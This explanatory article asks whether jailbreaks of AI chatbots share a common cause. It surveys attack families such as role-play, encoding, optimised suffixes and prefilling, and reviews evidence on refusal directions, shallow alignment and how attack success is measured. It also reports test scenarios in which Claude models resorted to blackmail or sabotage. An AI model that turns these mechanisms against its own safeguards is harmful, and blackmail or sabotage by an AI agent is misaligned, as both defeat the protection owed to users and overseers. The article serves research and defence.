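# Do different jailbreaks of AI chatbots share one underlying cause?

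## What jailbreaks are and what a common cause would mean

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt or conversation that gets an AI chatbot to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies train chatbots to turn down requests for help with crime, weapons or abuse, and people have shared ways around that training since the first release of ChatGPT. Some methods ask the model to play a part in a story, some put the request into code, and some add a string of characters that makes no sense to people. Researchers disagree about the common-cause claim, which is that these different kinds of attack exploit one underlying weakness. If it is true, one good repair might stop even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Otherwise, developers will have to find and fix several weaknesses.

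### How a chatbot is made and what refusal is

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers run the model on trillions of tokens and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. In instruction training, developers teach it to answer by giving it requests paired with good answers to imitate, then comparing answers or scoring them individually to train it toward the better ones. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to respond to harmful requests with a refusal or a harmless alternative.

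These stages differ greatly in length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose makers publish every step of development. Pretraining the larger version, including two short follow-up stages, took about 47 days. Everything after that, including training for mathematics, coding and general conversation, took about nine.

In practice, the stages of training don't strictly follow the order listed. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes filtering the pretraining data for safety, so some safety work comes before the model can hold a conversation. Instruction and safety training also overlap. A finished chatbot is therefore the product of several kinds of training, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) names three aims behind them: predicting text, following instructions and staying safe.

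Refusal used to be close to a yes-or-no matter. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI trained its earlier models to comply fully or decline outright, depending on the intent that the prompt seemed to show. The result was brittle. OpenAI's o3 model answered a neutrally worded technical question about pyrotechnics, then refused a version that asked for the same information in more suspicious terms. For GPT-5 the company moved the emphasis from the user's intent to the content of the answer. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that points to something safer. The reward in the last phase of this training is a product:

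$$r = h \times s$$

Here *h* is the helpfulness of the answer and *s* its safety, each between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and scores zero overall, however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can score well on both. Such a model often gives a safe partial answer where an older one would have refused, so the lack of a refusal is now weaker evidence that an attack succeeded.

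### The main attack families

In the definition that Wei and colleagues use, an attacker starts with a prompt that the model is supposed to refuse, submits a modified version, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that make the modification by the same visible method. Six families come up again and again in the research:

- Playing a character: the prompt sets up a persona or a fictional scene and places the request inside it.
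- Rewording: the request stays in ordinary language but changes in tone, framing or argument. Attackers often have a second language model write the new versions and revise them after each failure.
- Encoding: the request arrives as a cipher, as computer code, in a language with little training data, or in pieces that the model has to put together.
- Computer-optimised suffixes: a search program adds characters to the request and keeps the changes that make a compliant answer more likely. The result often reads as gibberish.
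- Starting the model's answer for it: the attacker gets the answer to open with words of agreement, either by asking for them or, where the software allows it, by writing them in directly.
- Long conversations: the attacker begins with harmless questions and approaches the real request over many turns. *JailMeter* (2026) lists a variant that spreads harmless-looking fragments over several turns and asks the model to combine them.

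The borders between families of jailbreaks are partly a matter of choice. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attacks into seven families by how they get past safeguards, including one for persuasion and another for overloading the model's attention. *SoK* (2026), a survey, also has seven types, but one of them consists of attacks that another language model writes, whatever their form. A claim that different jailbreaks share a cause is therefore only as strong as the differences between the jailbreaks in the sample, so five kinds of role-play would be a poor test of it.

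### Three meanings of "universal"

Researchers call a jailbreak "universal" if it works on many requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently get past a model's safeguards on most of the target questions in a given domain. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes later tests in which every attack tried failed against two leading models.

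A universal jailbreak shows that a weakness is not tied to one subject, but it does not show that other techniques use the same weakness. Suppose that an encoding attack and a role-play attack are both universal, meaning that each works on every harmful request in a test. The encoding attack might succeed because safety training never included encoded text, and the role-play attack because the instruction to stay in character outweighs the training to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar in an earlier safeguard that used separate filters for prompts and answers. Some attackers scattered the request so that the prompt filter missed it, and others had the model disguise its output so that the answer filter missed it. Closing either gap would have left the other open.

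"Universal" can also suggest that an attack works on many models, which researchers usually call transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the 10,329 prompts on 20 openly available models. They measured how similar two models were by giving both the same harmless prompts and checking whether they represented the same ones as close together. The more similar the models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not only gaps in safety training.

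That result bears on where weaknesses come from, but it doesn't show how many there are. Two houses built from the same plans can share both a weak back door and a loose window, and a burglar's method for either one works on both houses. Two similar models could likewise share ten separate flaws, with each attack transferring because it exploits a different one.

The common-cause claim is that many families of attack exploit the same weakness, so supporting it requires comparing the families with each other. The claim could be true even of attacks that are neither universal nor transferable. For example, a suffix optimised for a single request on a single model might work by disturbing the same internal process as a role-play prompt.

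### Where a cause might lie

People who seem to disagree about why jailbreaks work are sometimes answering different questions, because jailbreaks can be explained at different levels. An explanation based on training points to something about how developers made the model, such as a conflict between its aims or a gap in its safety data. One based on outputs points to a regularity in the model's answers, such as the first few words determining the rest. One based on activations (the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for a piece of text) points to a change in these numbers while the model processes the prompt.

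Jailbreaks can share one cause at one level and have several at another. Many separate gaps in training might all weaken the same internal signal, or a single flaw in training might produce different internal changes for different attacks.

Any of these explanations can end up merely restating that the attack worked. If a jailbreak's success is the only evidence that "the safety training did not generalise to this prompt", the same can be said of every successful jailbreak. To be more informative, an explanation at the training level has to predict which unfamiliar prompts will succeed before anyone tries them. It also has to predict that changing the training to remove the supposed cause will weaken attacks from several families together. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) has the kind of design that such a test needs. It trains each of three untuned models on the same 16,000 harmless prompts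 and 4,000 safety prompts by three methods: plain imitation, imitation with written reasoning before each safety decision, and preference training. Because the data stay fixed, differences in the outcome point to the training method.

An output-level explanation should identify which part of the answer determines whether a jailbreak succeeds. If it is the opening words, then protecting them should stop jailbreaks that use encoded requests or long conversations, as well as those that tamper with the opening directly. An attack that succeeds even though the answer opens with a refusal would be evidence against this explanation.

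The risk of circular reasoning is greatest when researchers compare activations. Every successful jailbreak ends in something other than a refusal, so the activations that produce the answer must resemble each other at some point shortly before it appears. A shared pattern at that point is therefore very weak evidence of a common cause. A shared pattern is informative if researchers can measure it before the answer starts, if a measurement built on one family of jailbreaks predicts success and failure within another, and if changing the pattern changes what the model does.

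### Directions, probes and steering

Most of the internal evidence rests on directions. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some concept varies, and the usual way to find one is the difference of means. Researchers collect a set of prompts *A* that has a property and a set *B* that lacks it, record the activation *a*(*x*) for each prompt *x* at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

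$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} a(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a(x)$$

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions for this step. They repeated it at every layer and several positions in the text, then kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal.

A real activation holds thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction, (3, 4).

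Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, ignoring their lengths:

$$\cos(r, q) = \frac{r \cdot q}{\|r\|\,\|q\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for directions at right angles, to −1 for opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Their products sum to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and dividing by 5×5 = 25 gives 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0. *HARC* (2026) considers a value near zero for the two directions that matter most in this field, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. If they are almost at right angles, a model can register a prompt as harmful without refusing it.

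A direction's meaning depends on the two sets of prompts used to compute it. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. This ties the direction more closely to refusal but also makes it less surprising that successful jailbreaks score low on it. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) computed a separate direction for each type of jailbreak by comparing the same requests with and without the attack. The subtraction always picks up whatever differs between the sets, including length and style. To limit this when measuring harmfulness, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT make each harmful question harmless while keeping most of its wording.

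A probe is a small classifier that reads a fact off the activations. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers can use a probe as a cheap alarm for harmful conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues do. For the question of common causes, the useful version is a held-out attack test: train the probe on some families and try it on one that it has never met. A probe that works only on familiar families may have learned the look of the attacks. Even one that passes shows only that the information is present, since a model can carry information that has no influence on its answer.

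Steering addresses influence. Researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and watch whether its behaviour changes:

$$a' = a + \alpha r$$

With α = 1, the average harmless activation in the example moves from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where the harmful prompts lie, and a negative α moves it the other way. Arditi and colleagues found that adding their direction made models refuse innocent requests. Steering experiments need a control because any large change to the activations can disrupt a model's output. Ball and colleagues took jailbreaks that had all succeeded and subtracted a random vector of the same length as their jailbreak directions. The success rate fell from 100% to between 57% and 71%, depending on the model, and some of the apparent refusals were broken-off text. A meaningful direction has to lower the success rate much more than a random vector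 does.

### Attack success rate

All of these methods depend on knowing which attacks worked. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attempts judged successful}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Whether a jailbreak counts as a success depends on how the answer is judged. Early studies searched each answer for stock phrases of apology and counted it as a success if they found none. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that this method can greatly overstate success. When requests were translated into languages with little training data, a phrase search put the success rate at 96.0% across three models. A stricter grader, which checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, put it at 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 answers chosen for review from one of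 the models, the model had only translated the request back into English.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had measured the same bias against human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching scored answers 0.484 too high, while the paper's own grader, which gives refusals zero and rates other answers on quality, scored them 0.012 too high. Phrase matching overscores partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a test of hard science questions dropped from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other.

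Newer graders are better, but their accuracy varies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on answers that contained no open refusal. When the grader from JailbreakBench, a widely used test suite, marked an answer as a success, people disagreed about 35% of the time. Graders can also miss successes. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier found no successes for one storytelling attack, while the stricter grader found a success rate of 37.3%.

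Retries raise the success rate too, because many studies count a request as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% with 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2, an older model from Meta, 100 times each. Half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, even according to the stricter grader. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the grader measures it accurately.

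A lenient grader counts some failed attacks as successes, which inflates the measured success rate and can also distort the search for a common cause. A researcher who looks inside the model for what the "successful" translation attacks share with role-play attacks may be studying a model that failed to process the task correctly, and could mistake that failure for a second cause of jailbreaks.

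## The view that safety training conflicts with other training and covers too little

An early explanation of jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways. It conflicts with other things that developers train a model to do (competing objectives), and it covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle (mismatched generalization). The models they tested are now several generations old, but the two categories are still widely used. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports a separate safety score for each, using about 30 jailbreak methods along with automated attacks, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) divides attacks in the same way before introducing a new defence.

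### Competing objectives

On most prompts, predicting text, following instructions and staying safe call for similar answers. When they call for different answers, they are called "competing objectives". An attacker words the request so that the model's other training strongly discourages every safe answer.

Attacks that dictate the start of the model's answer show how this conflict would work. The attacker makes a harmful request and adds an instruction to open the answer with some cheerful words of agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening. In the text it was pretrained on, a refusal almost never follows an enthusiastic yes. Pretraining therefore makes the model much less likely to refuse at that point, and it goes on to answer the harmful request.

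In a related attack, the user forbids the model from using the usual wording of refusals. A model that obeys is less likely to begin with a refusal, and once it starts answering, it tends to finish. Wei and colleagues give a similar explanation for popular role-play prompts, which contain dense instructions for playing a character and may also dictate how the answer begins.

They trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises, and give InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, as their example. In simplified form, its objective is

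$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(\text{pretraining text})]$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before this stage, and *R* is the score for π's answers. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and the last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The constants β and γ set the weights of these two terms. Only *R* can reward a safe answer, and the other two terms keep the model close to what it was.

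A short calculation makes the consequence concrete. Leave out the last term, and suppose that every refusal earns one score and every harmful answer another. The model that maximises the objective then satisfies

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{comply})} = \frac{P_0(\text{refuse})}{P_0(\text{comply})} \times e^{(R_{\text{refuse}} - R_{\text{comply}})/\beta}$$

where *P*₀ stands for the probabilities before this stage. Suppose the final factor is 1,000. If the original model was equally likely to refuse or answer a plain harmful request, the trained model refuses 1,000 times for every time it answers. Now suppose that, after an opening full of agreement, the original model would refuse once for every 100,000 answers. Multiplying by 1,000 gives one refusal for every 100 answers. Real training never reaches this ideal optimum, but the example shows how safety training can apply at full strength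 and still fail to produce a refusal.

### Mismatched generalization

Encoded requests show how safety training can cover too little. Pretraining text includes more than ordinary prose, and a large model can learn from it to read a standard computer encoding well enough to follow instructions written in it. Safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples, which probably includes few or no harmful requests in that encoding. The model therefore never learns to refuse these requests, and it follows them as it would other instructions.

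On this account, a jailbreak can work because the request lies outside the range of inputs that trigger a refusal, so the attacker doesn't need to argue, dictate the opening of the reply or forbid an apology. Wei and colleagues extend the idea to requests in other languages, requests with sensitive words replaced or split up, prompts that bury the request among many unrelated ones, and requests for answers in unusual formats.

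### The 2023 experiments

The study tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 30 prompt designs, including a control that sent each request unchanged. The main set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's published testing of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's own tests. These requests were a hard test for jailbreaks because the companies had used such examples to guide their safety training. The authors read every answer and marked it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

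They then tested the three most successful attacks with 317 more requests, using only GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. GPT-4 had written these requests, and the authors kept only those that both models refused without a jailbreak. To avoid tailoring attacks to this set, they did not look at it until they had finished collecting data.

Attacks succeeded on all 32 curated requests and on over 96% of requests overall. These figures assume an attacker who can try several methods, since a request counted as broken if any one of them worked. The attacker had 28 attempts at each curated request and three at each held-out request. Success rates on the held-out requests were 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The strongest single attack on GPT-4, which combined several simple techniques, succeeded on 94% of the curated requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude. Simple techniques did much worse alone. Dictating an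 agreeable opening worked on 22% of requests for GPT-4 and none for Claude, and encoding worked on 34% and 38%. The answers were not graded for quality, so some of these successes may have been useless to an attacker.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. A role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of the 32 curated requests with GPT-4 failed on all of them with Claude, which refused even a harmless request made with the same prompt. Other attacks still succeeded on all 32 requests, so the training did not remove a weakness that all the attacks depended on.

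### What changing the instructions adds

Wei and colleagues tested whether long, peculiar prompts succeed simply because they confuse the model. They ran ablations, which change one part of a prompt to see whether that part matters. When they replaced the dictated words of agreement with a plain greeting, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. They also reversed the rules in the prompt that forbids refusal phrases, for instance by inviting the model to apologise. The success rate then fell from 25% to zero on GPT-4 and from 16% to zero on Claude.

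The reversed rules are the better test because the altered prompt is about as long and strange as the original and still gives the model detailed instructions, but following them no longer discourages refusal. If length or oddity were enough, some of these prompts should have succeeded. The greeting experiment is weaker evidence because successful requests on GPT-4 fell from seven to two, which could be chance, and both versions failed every time on Claude.

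These experiments show that the content of the instructions matters, but not that the instructions work because of a conflict in training. To test that, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different balances between safety and other training goals, which outsiders cannot do with a company's closed model. The authors acknowledge that they had only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

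The encoding experiments make the two faults harder to separate. With GPT-4, encoding only the request worked on 9% of the curated set, asking only for an encoded answer worked on 6%, and doing both worked on 34%. If missing coverage of encoded requests were the whole explanation, encoding the request alone should have achieved most of that 34%. The paper suggests that the beginning of an answer influences whether the rest becomes a refusal, and that beginning the answer in code therefore helps the attack. Attacks that dictate an answer's opening exploit the same property, so the leading example of mismatched generalization partly depends on a mechanism from the other category. This explanation also fits the idea of shallow alignment, which is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer.

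### Scale and safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, because a larger model trained on the same objective faces the same conflict and gains abilities that safety training may not cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoded requests, so 91% of its answers were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. The best role-play prompt, however, succeeded more often with GPT-3.5 Turbo (97% of requests) than with GPT-4 (75%). These models differed in training as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

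Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacking two families of open models with added suffixes. Most of the tasks involved classifying text, so the researchers could include models too small to hold a useful conversation. Without safety training, size gave no reliable protection. When the models judged film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest, over a thousand times its size, less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size.

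When trained against the attacks, larger models learned the defence from fewer examples and often applied it better in a new attack setting. Howe and colleagues also found that doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computing power favoured the attacker. That advantage shrank as models grew, and they think it could eventually reverse. The results support the narrow claim that scale alone is not enough, but they also suggest that scale makes good safety training more effective. They cover only one attack family, and leave open whether larger models handle encoding or role-play attacks better.

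Newer chatbots have improved in ways that the 2023 data could not show. In the AI Security Leaderboard tests, two leading models withstood every attack tried, so these particular attacks don't always work. The tests don't show that model size was the reason, because developers have also changed their training methods and added separate safeguards.

The other conclusion of the 2023 study was that models need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter cannot flag a harmful request written in an encoding it cannot decode. Human reviewers have the same problem, which grows as models learn subtler ways to hide information in text. In the study, GPT-4 itself helped disguise requests by picking out the words a filter was likely to notice.

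Current models make that concern more pressing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the model's text could therefore miss more of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is responding with monitors that inspect activations. These could loosen the parity requirement, because a probe need not be able to decode a message if the model has already decoded it and the meaning appears in its activations. However, Lindsey describes priorities for catching unwanted behaviour in general and reports no measurements of jailbreaks.

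### One cause or two

Developers pretrain a model on very broad data and then add safety training on a narrower set. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization both arise from this process, so at that level they have a common source. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that jailbreaks are inherent to how developers currently train models, and suggest that fully solving competing objectives may require teaching human values from pretraining onward.

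The two faults still need different repairs. In the equation above, an opening full of agreement lowers the original model's odds of refusal. An encoded request can leave those odds unchanged but shrink the factor from safety training, from 1,000 towards 1. Adding encoded requests to the safety data would restore that factor for encoded prompts, but would not counter the agreeable opening. Giving safety more weight in training could counter the opening, but would not help with inputs that the training does not cover. For this field, a common cause should be one whose repair weakens many attack families, and by that standard these are two causes.

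Conflicting training and limited coverage can also occur together. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studies prompts that leave harmful text unfinished for the model to continue. Safety training on some kinds of these prompts failed to protect models against other kinds and made them more vulnerable to most of them. This looks like a failure of coverage. The paper also finds that learning to refuse abruptly conflicts with the model's pretrained tendency to continue text coherently.

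Gaps in what safety training covers do not easily explain other failures. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes cases in which a model identifies a request as risky in one step and overrides that judgement in a later one. The model has detected the risk in these cases, so the fault must lie in how it responds to it.

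*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking a "failure of invariance," a phrase that can describe both faults. The harmful intent stays the same, but a change in the prompt's surface form moves the model away from refusing. This explains little, since it nearly restates the definition of a jailbreak, but it does suggest a repair: training the model to answer a disguised request as it would the plain one. The paper does this with 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions, then tests the model on 100 different requests in the same format. This tests whether the training generalizes to new subjects, but not to other kinds of disguise.

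### Whether the categories can fit anything

Categories this broad risk circular reasoning, because a researcher can fit almost any successful jailbreak to one of them afterwards. The 2023 paper puts requests for a particular writing style under competing objectives, because a model's formal refusals don't suit the style, but it puts requests for unusual output formats under mismatched generalization. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, present attacks that combine a persona with other familiar framings as evidence of mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to resist the parts but not the combination. Wei and colleagues, however, had put role-play under competing objectives.

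The best reply is that the categories guided the design of new attacks. On Claude v1.3, the two strongest attacks built from them succeeded on 81% and 84% of the curated requests, while the best of four prompts from a public jailbreak-sharing site succeeded on 9%. The advantage was smaller on GPT-4, where one public prompt reached 75% and only one of the new attacks did better.

The two principles could be useful for designing attacks even if they are wrong about why jailbreaks work. The study had no comparison group of equally skilled people designing attacks without them, so it cannot show how much they contributed. The principles also led to some weak attacks. Simply replacing characters worked on 9% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 3% for requests sent unchanged. Safety training may have happened to cover this kind of substitution, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known that in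 advance.

One testable prediction of mismatched generalization is that an encoding should help an attacker only if the model can read it. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo fit this prediction, as do those for a letter-shifting cipher that GPT-4 handled poorly, where 62% of answers were unclear and only 16% were harmful. Predicting which readable inputs will get past safety training is harder, because it requires knowing what the safety data contained. Researchers can now look this up for fully published models such as Olmo 3. They could list the kinds of input missing from the safety data and predict that these will produce more harmful answers than the kinds included, before running the attacks.

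The competing-objectives explanation needs a similar test, one that measures the strength of the conflict before the attack. One candidate measure is the probability that the original model refuses after the same opening words. If this probability failed to predict which openings work best, the case for the explanation would be considerably weaker.

### Teaching reasons as well as refusals

Recent work at Anthropic suggests that mismatched generalization depends on the content of the safety training examples, as well as on how many kinds of input they cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which Claude, acting as an agent, could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They attribute the bad behaviour of Claude 4 models largely to a gap in coverage. Most of the safety training had used ordinary chat,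 without the software tools an agent has, and they think the model fell back on expectations from pretraining in unfamiliar settings.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers used answers that explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these answers reduced it to about 1%.

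They got an equally good result from a very different dataset, about one twenty-eighth the size of the large scenario set. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice guided by the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. This dataset also produced the best overall score in a broader automated audit, which checked for misconduct beyond the three test scenarios. Training on test-like cases had lowered the misconduct scores it targeted without improving held-out audit results as much.

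The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19%. More varied training also helped. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises improved behaviour in the agent scenarios, even though the exercises never required the tools.

Another experiment came close to following the 2023 suggestion that human values should be introduced during pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, written to resemble pretraining text. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers.

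Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model misbehaves in scenarios where nobody is searching for its weak points. They did not measure jailbreaks, and their findings may not apply there. A jailbreaker can try many disguises and needs only one to work, so a large fall in the average rate of misbehavior may leave the best disguise as effective as before. The researchers also treat jailbreaks differently, remarking in passing that direct training is sensible for a narrow problem such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak.

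In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, including jailbreaks, one at a time. Across the ten failures, the best methods carried over to a benchmark held out during development and to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, a new benchmark can consist of new requests that use familiar jailbreak techniques, so success on one is weaker evidence about coverage than success against held-out attacks.

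## The view that safety training changes only the start of an answer

A chatbot is unlikely to refuse once its answer has opened with words of agreement. Wei and colleagues explained this as a conflict between training aims. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the fault is more general, because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers and leaves later ones nearly as they were. They call this shallow safety alignment and describe it as a "shared underlying issue" behind four kinds of attack: optimised suffixes, prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer for it), unusual sampling settings, and fine-tuning (further training, here on harmful examples). Only the first two are strictly jailbreaks, because the others change the software settings or the model itself rather than the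 conversation.

### How a few words can make a model look safe

Qi and colleagues studied two small open chat models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and the base models they were built from. They used 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers, counting an answer as harmful only if it got the highest harm score. The chat models' refusals were formulaic. Llama 2 opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with the same phrase 96.7% of the time.

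The researchers then began the answers of base models, which had no safety training, with such refusal phrases. The Llama 2 base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but with a refusal phrase the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. In ordinary text, someone who has begun to decline rarely goes on to comply, and the base models had learned that pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut and teach the model little more than to begin with a refusal.

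To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at every position in a harmful answer. Their measure is the per-token KL divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is a harmful answer written in advance, and *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the part of *y* before position *k*. The sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. Both models receive the same harmful text before position *k*, and *D<sub>k</sub>* is zero if they make identical predictions for the next token.

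The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that at each position a model can only continue the harmful answer or turn away from it:

| Position | Base model continues | Safety-trained model continues | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.002 |

The first token accounts for 78% of the total divergence. Multiplying the probabilities in the third column gives a 0.5% chance that the safety-trained model writes all four harmful tokens. If an attacker supplies the first token, the chance that the model writes the other three is 52%. If the attacker supplies the first two, the chance that it writes the last two is 87%.

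In both families of real models, the divergence was also much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

### Why four attacks would follow

Prefilling is the simplest case because the attacker writes the opening tokens, the ones that safety training changed. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

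Suffix attacks also target the start of the answer, but indirectly. Attackers usually have the search program look for characters that maximise the probability of an agreeable opening, because optimising for an entire harmful answer is hard. This is enough only if the rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening.

Sampling settings matter because a chatbot picks each token partly at random, and some settings make it choose unlikely tokens more often. If only a short refusal phrase blocks a harmful answer, then over many attempts the model will sometimes skip the phrase and give the answer.

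Fine-tuning on an example penalises the model by −log *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. In the invented example, the safety-trained model's penalty is 4.6 for the first harmful token and 0.03 for the fourth, so nearly all the penalty comes from the opening. Qi and colleagues found this imbalance when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on a small set of harmful examples. After six updates, the model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the safety-trained opening. Training the same model to summarise conversations raised the rate to 23.4%.

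### Training a model to recover

These explanations came after the attacks, so they still had to be tested. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if shallowness causes the failures, deeper safety training should reduce them. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The rest of the time, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to break off and refuse. The resulting text is incoherent, because the instructions stop mid-sentence and turn into an apology. They also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful, and its score on a general quality test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

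The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. Attack success rates on Llama 2 fell too:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix, main request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix, set from the original attack paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, main request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
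| Sampling settings, set from the original attack paper | 84.3% | 1.0% |

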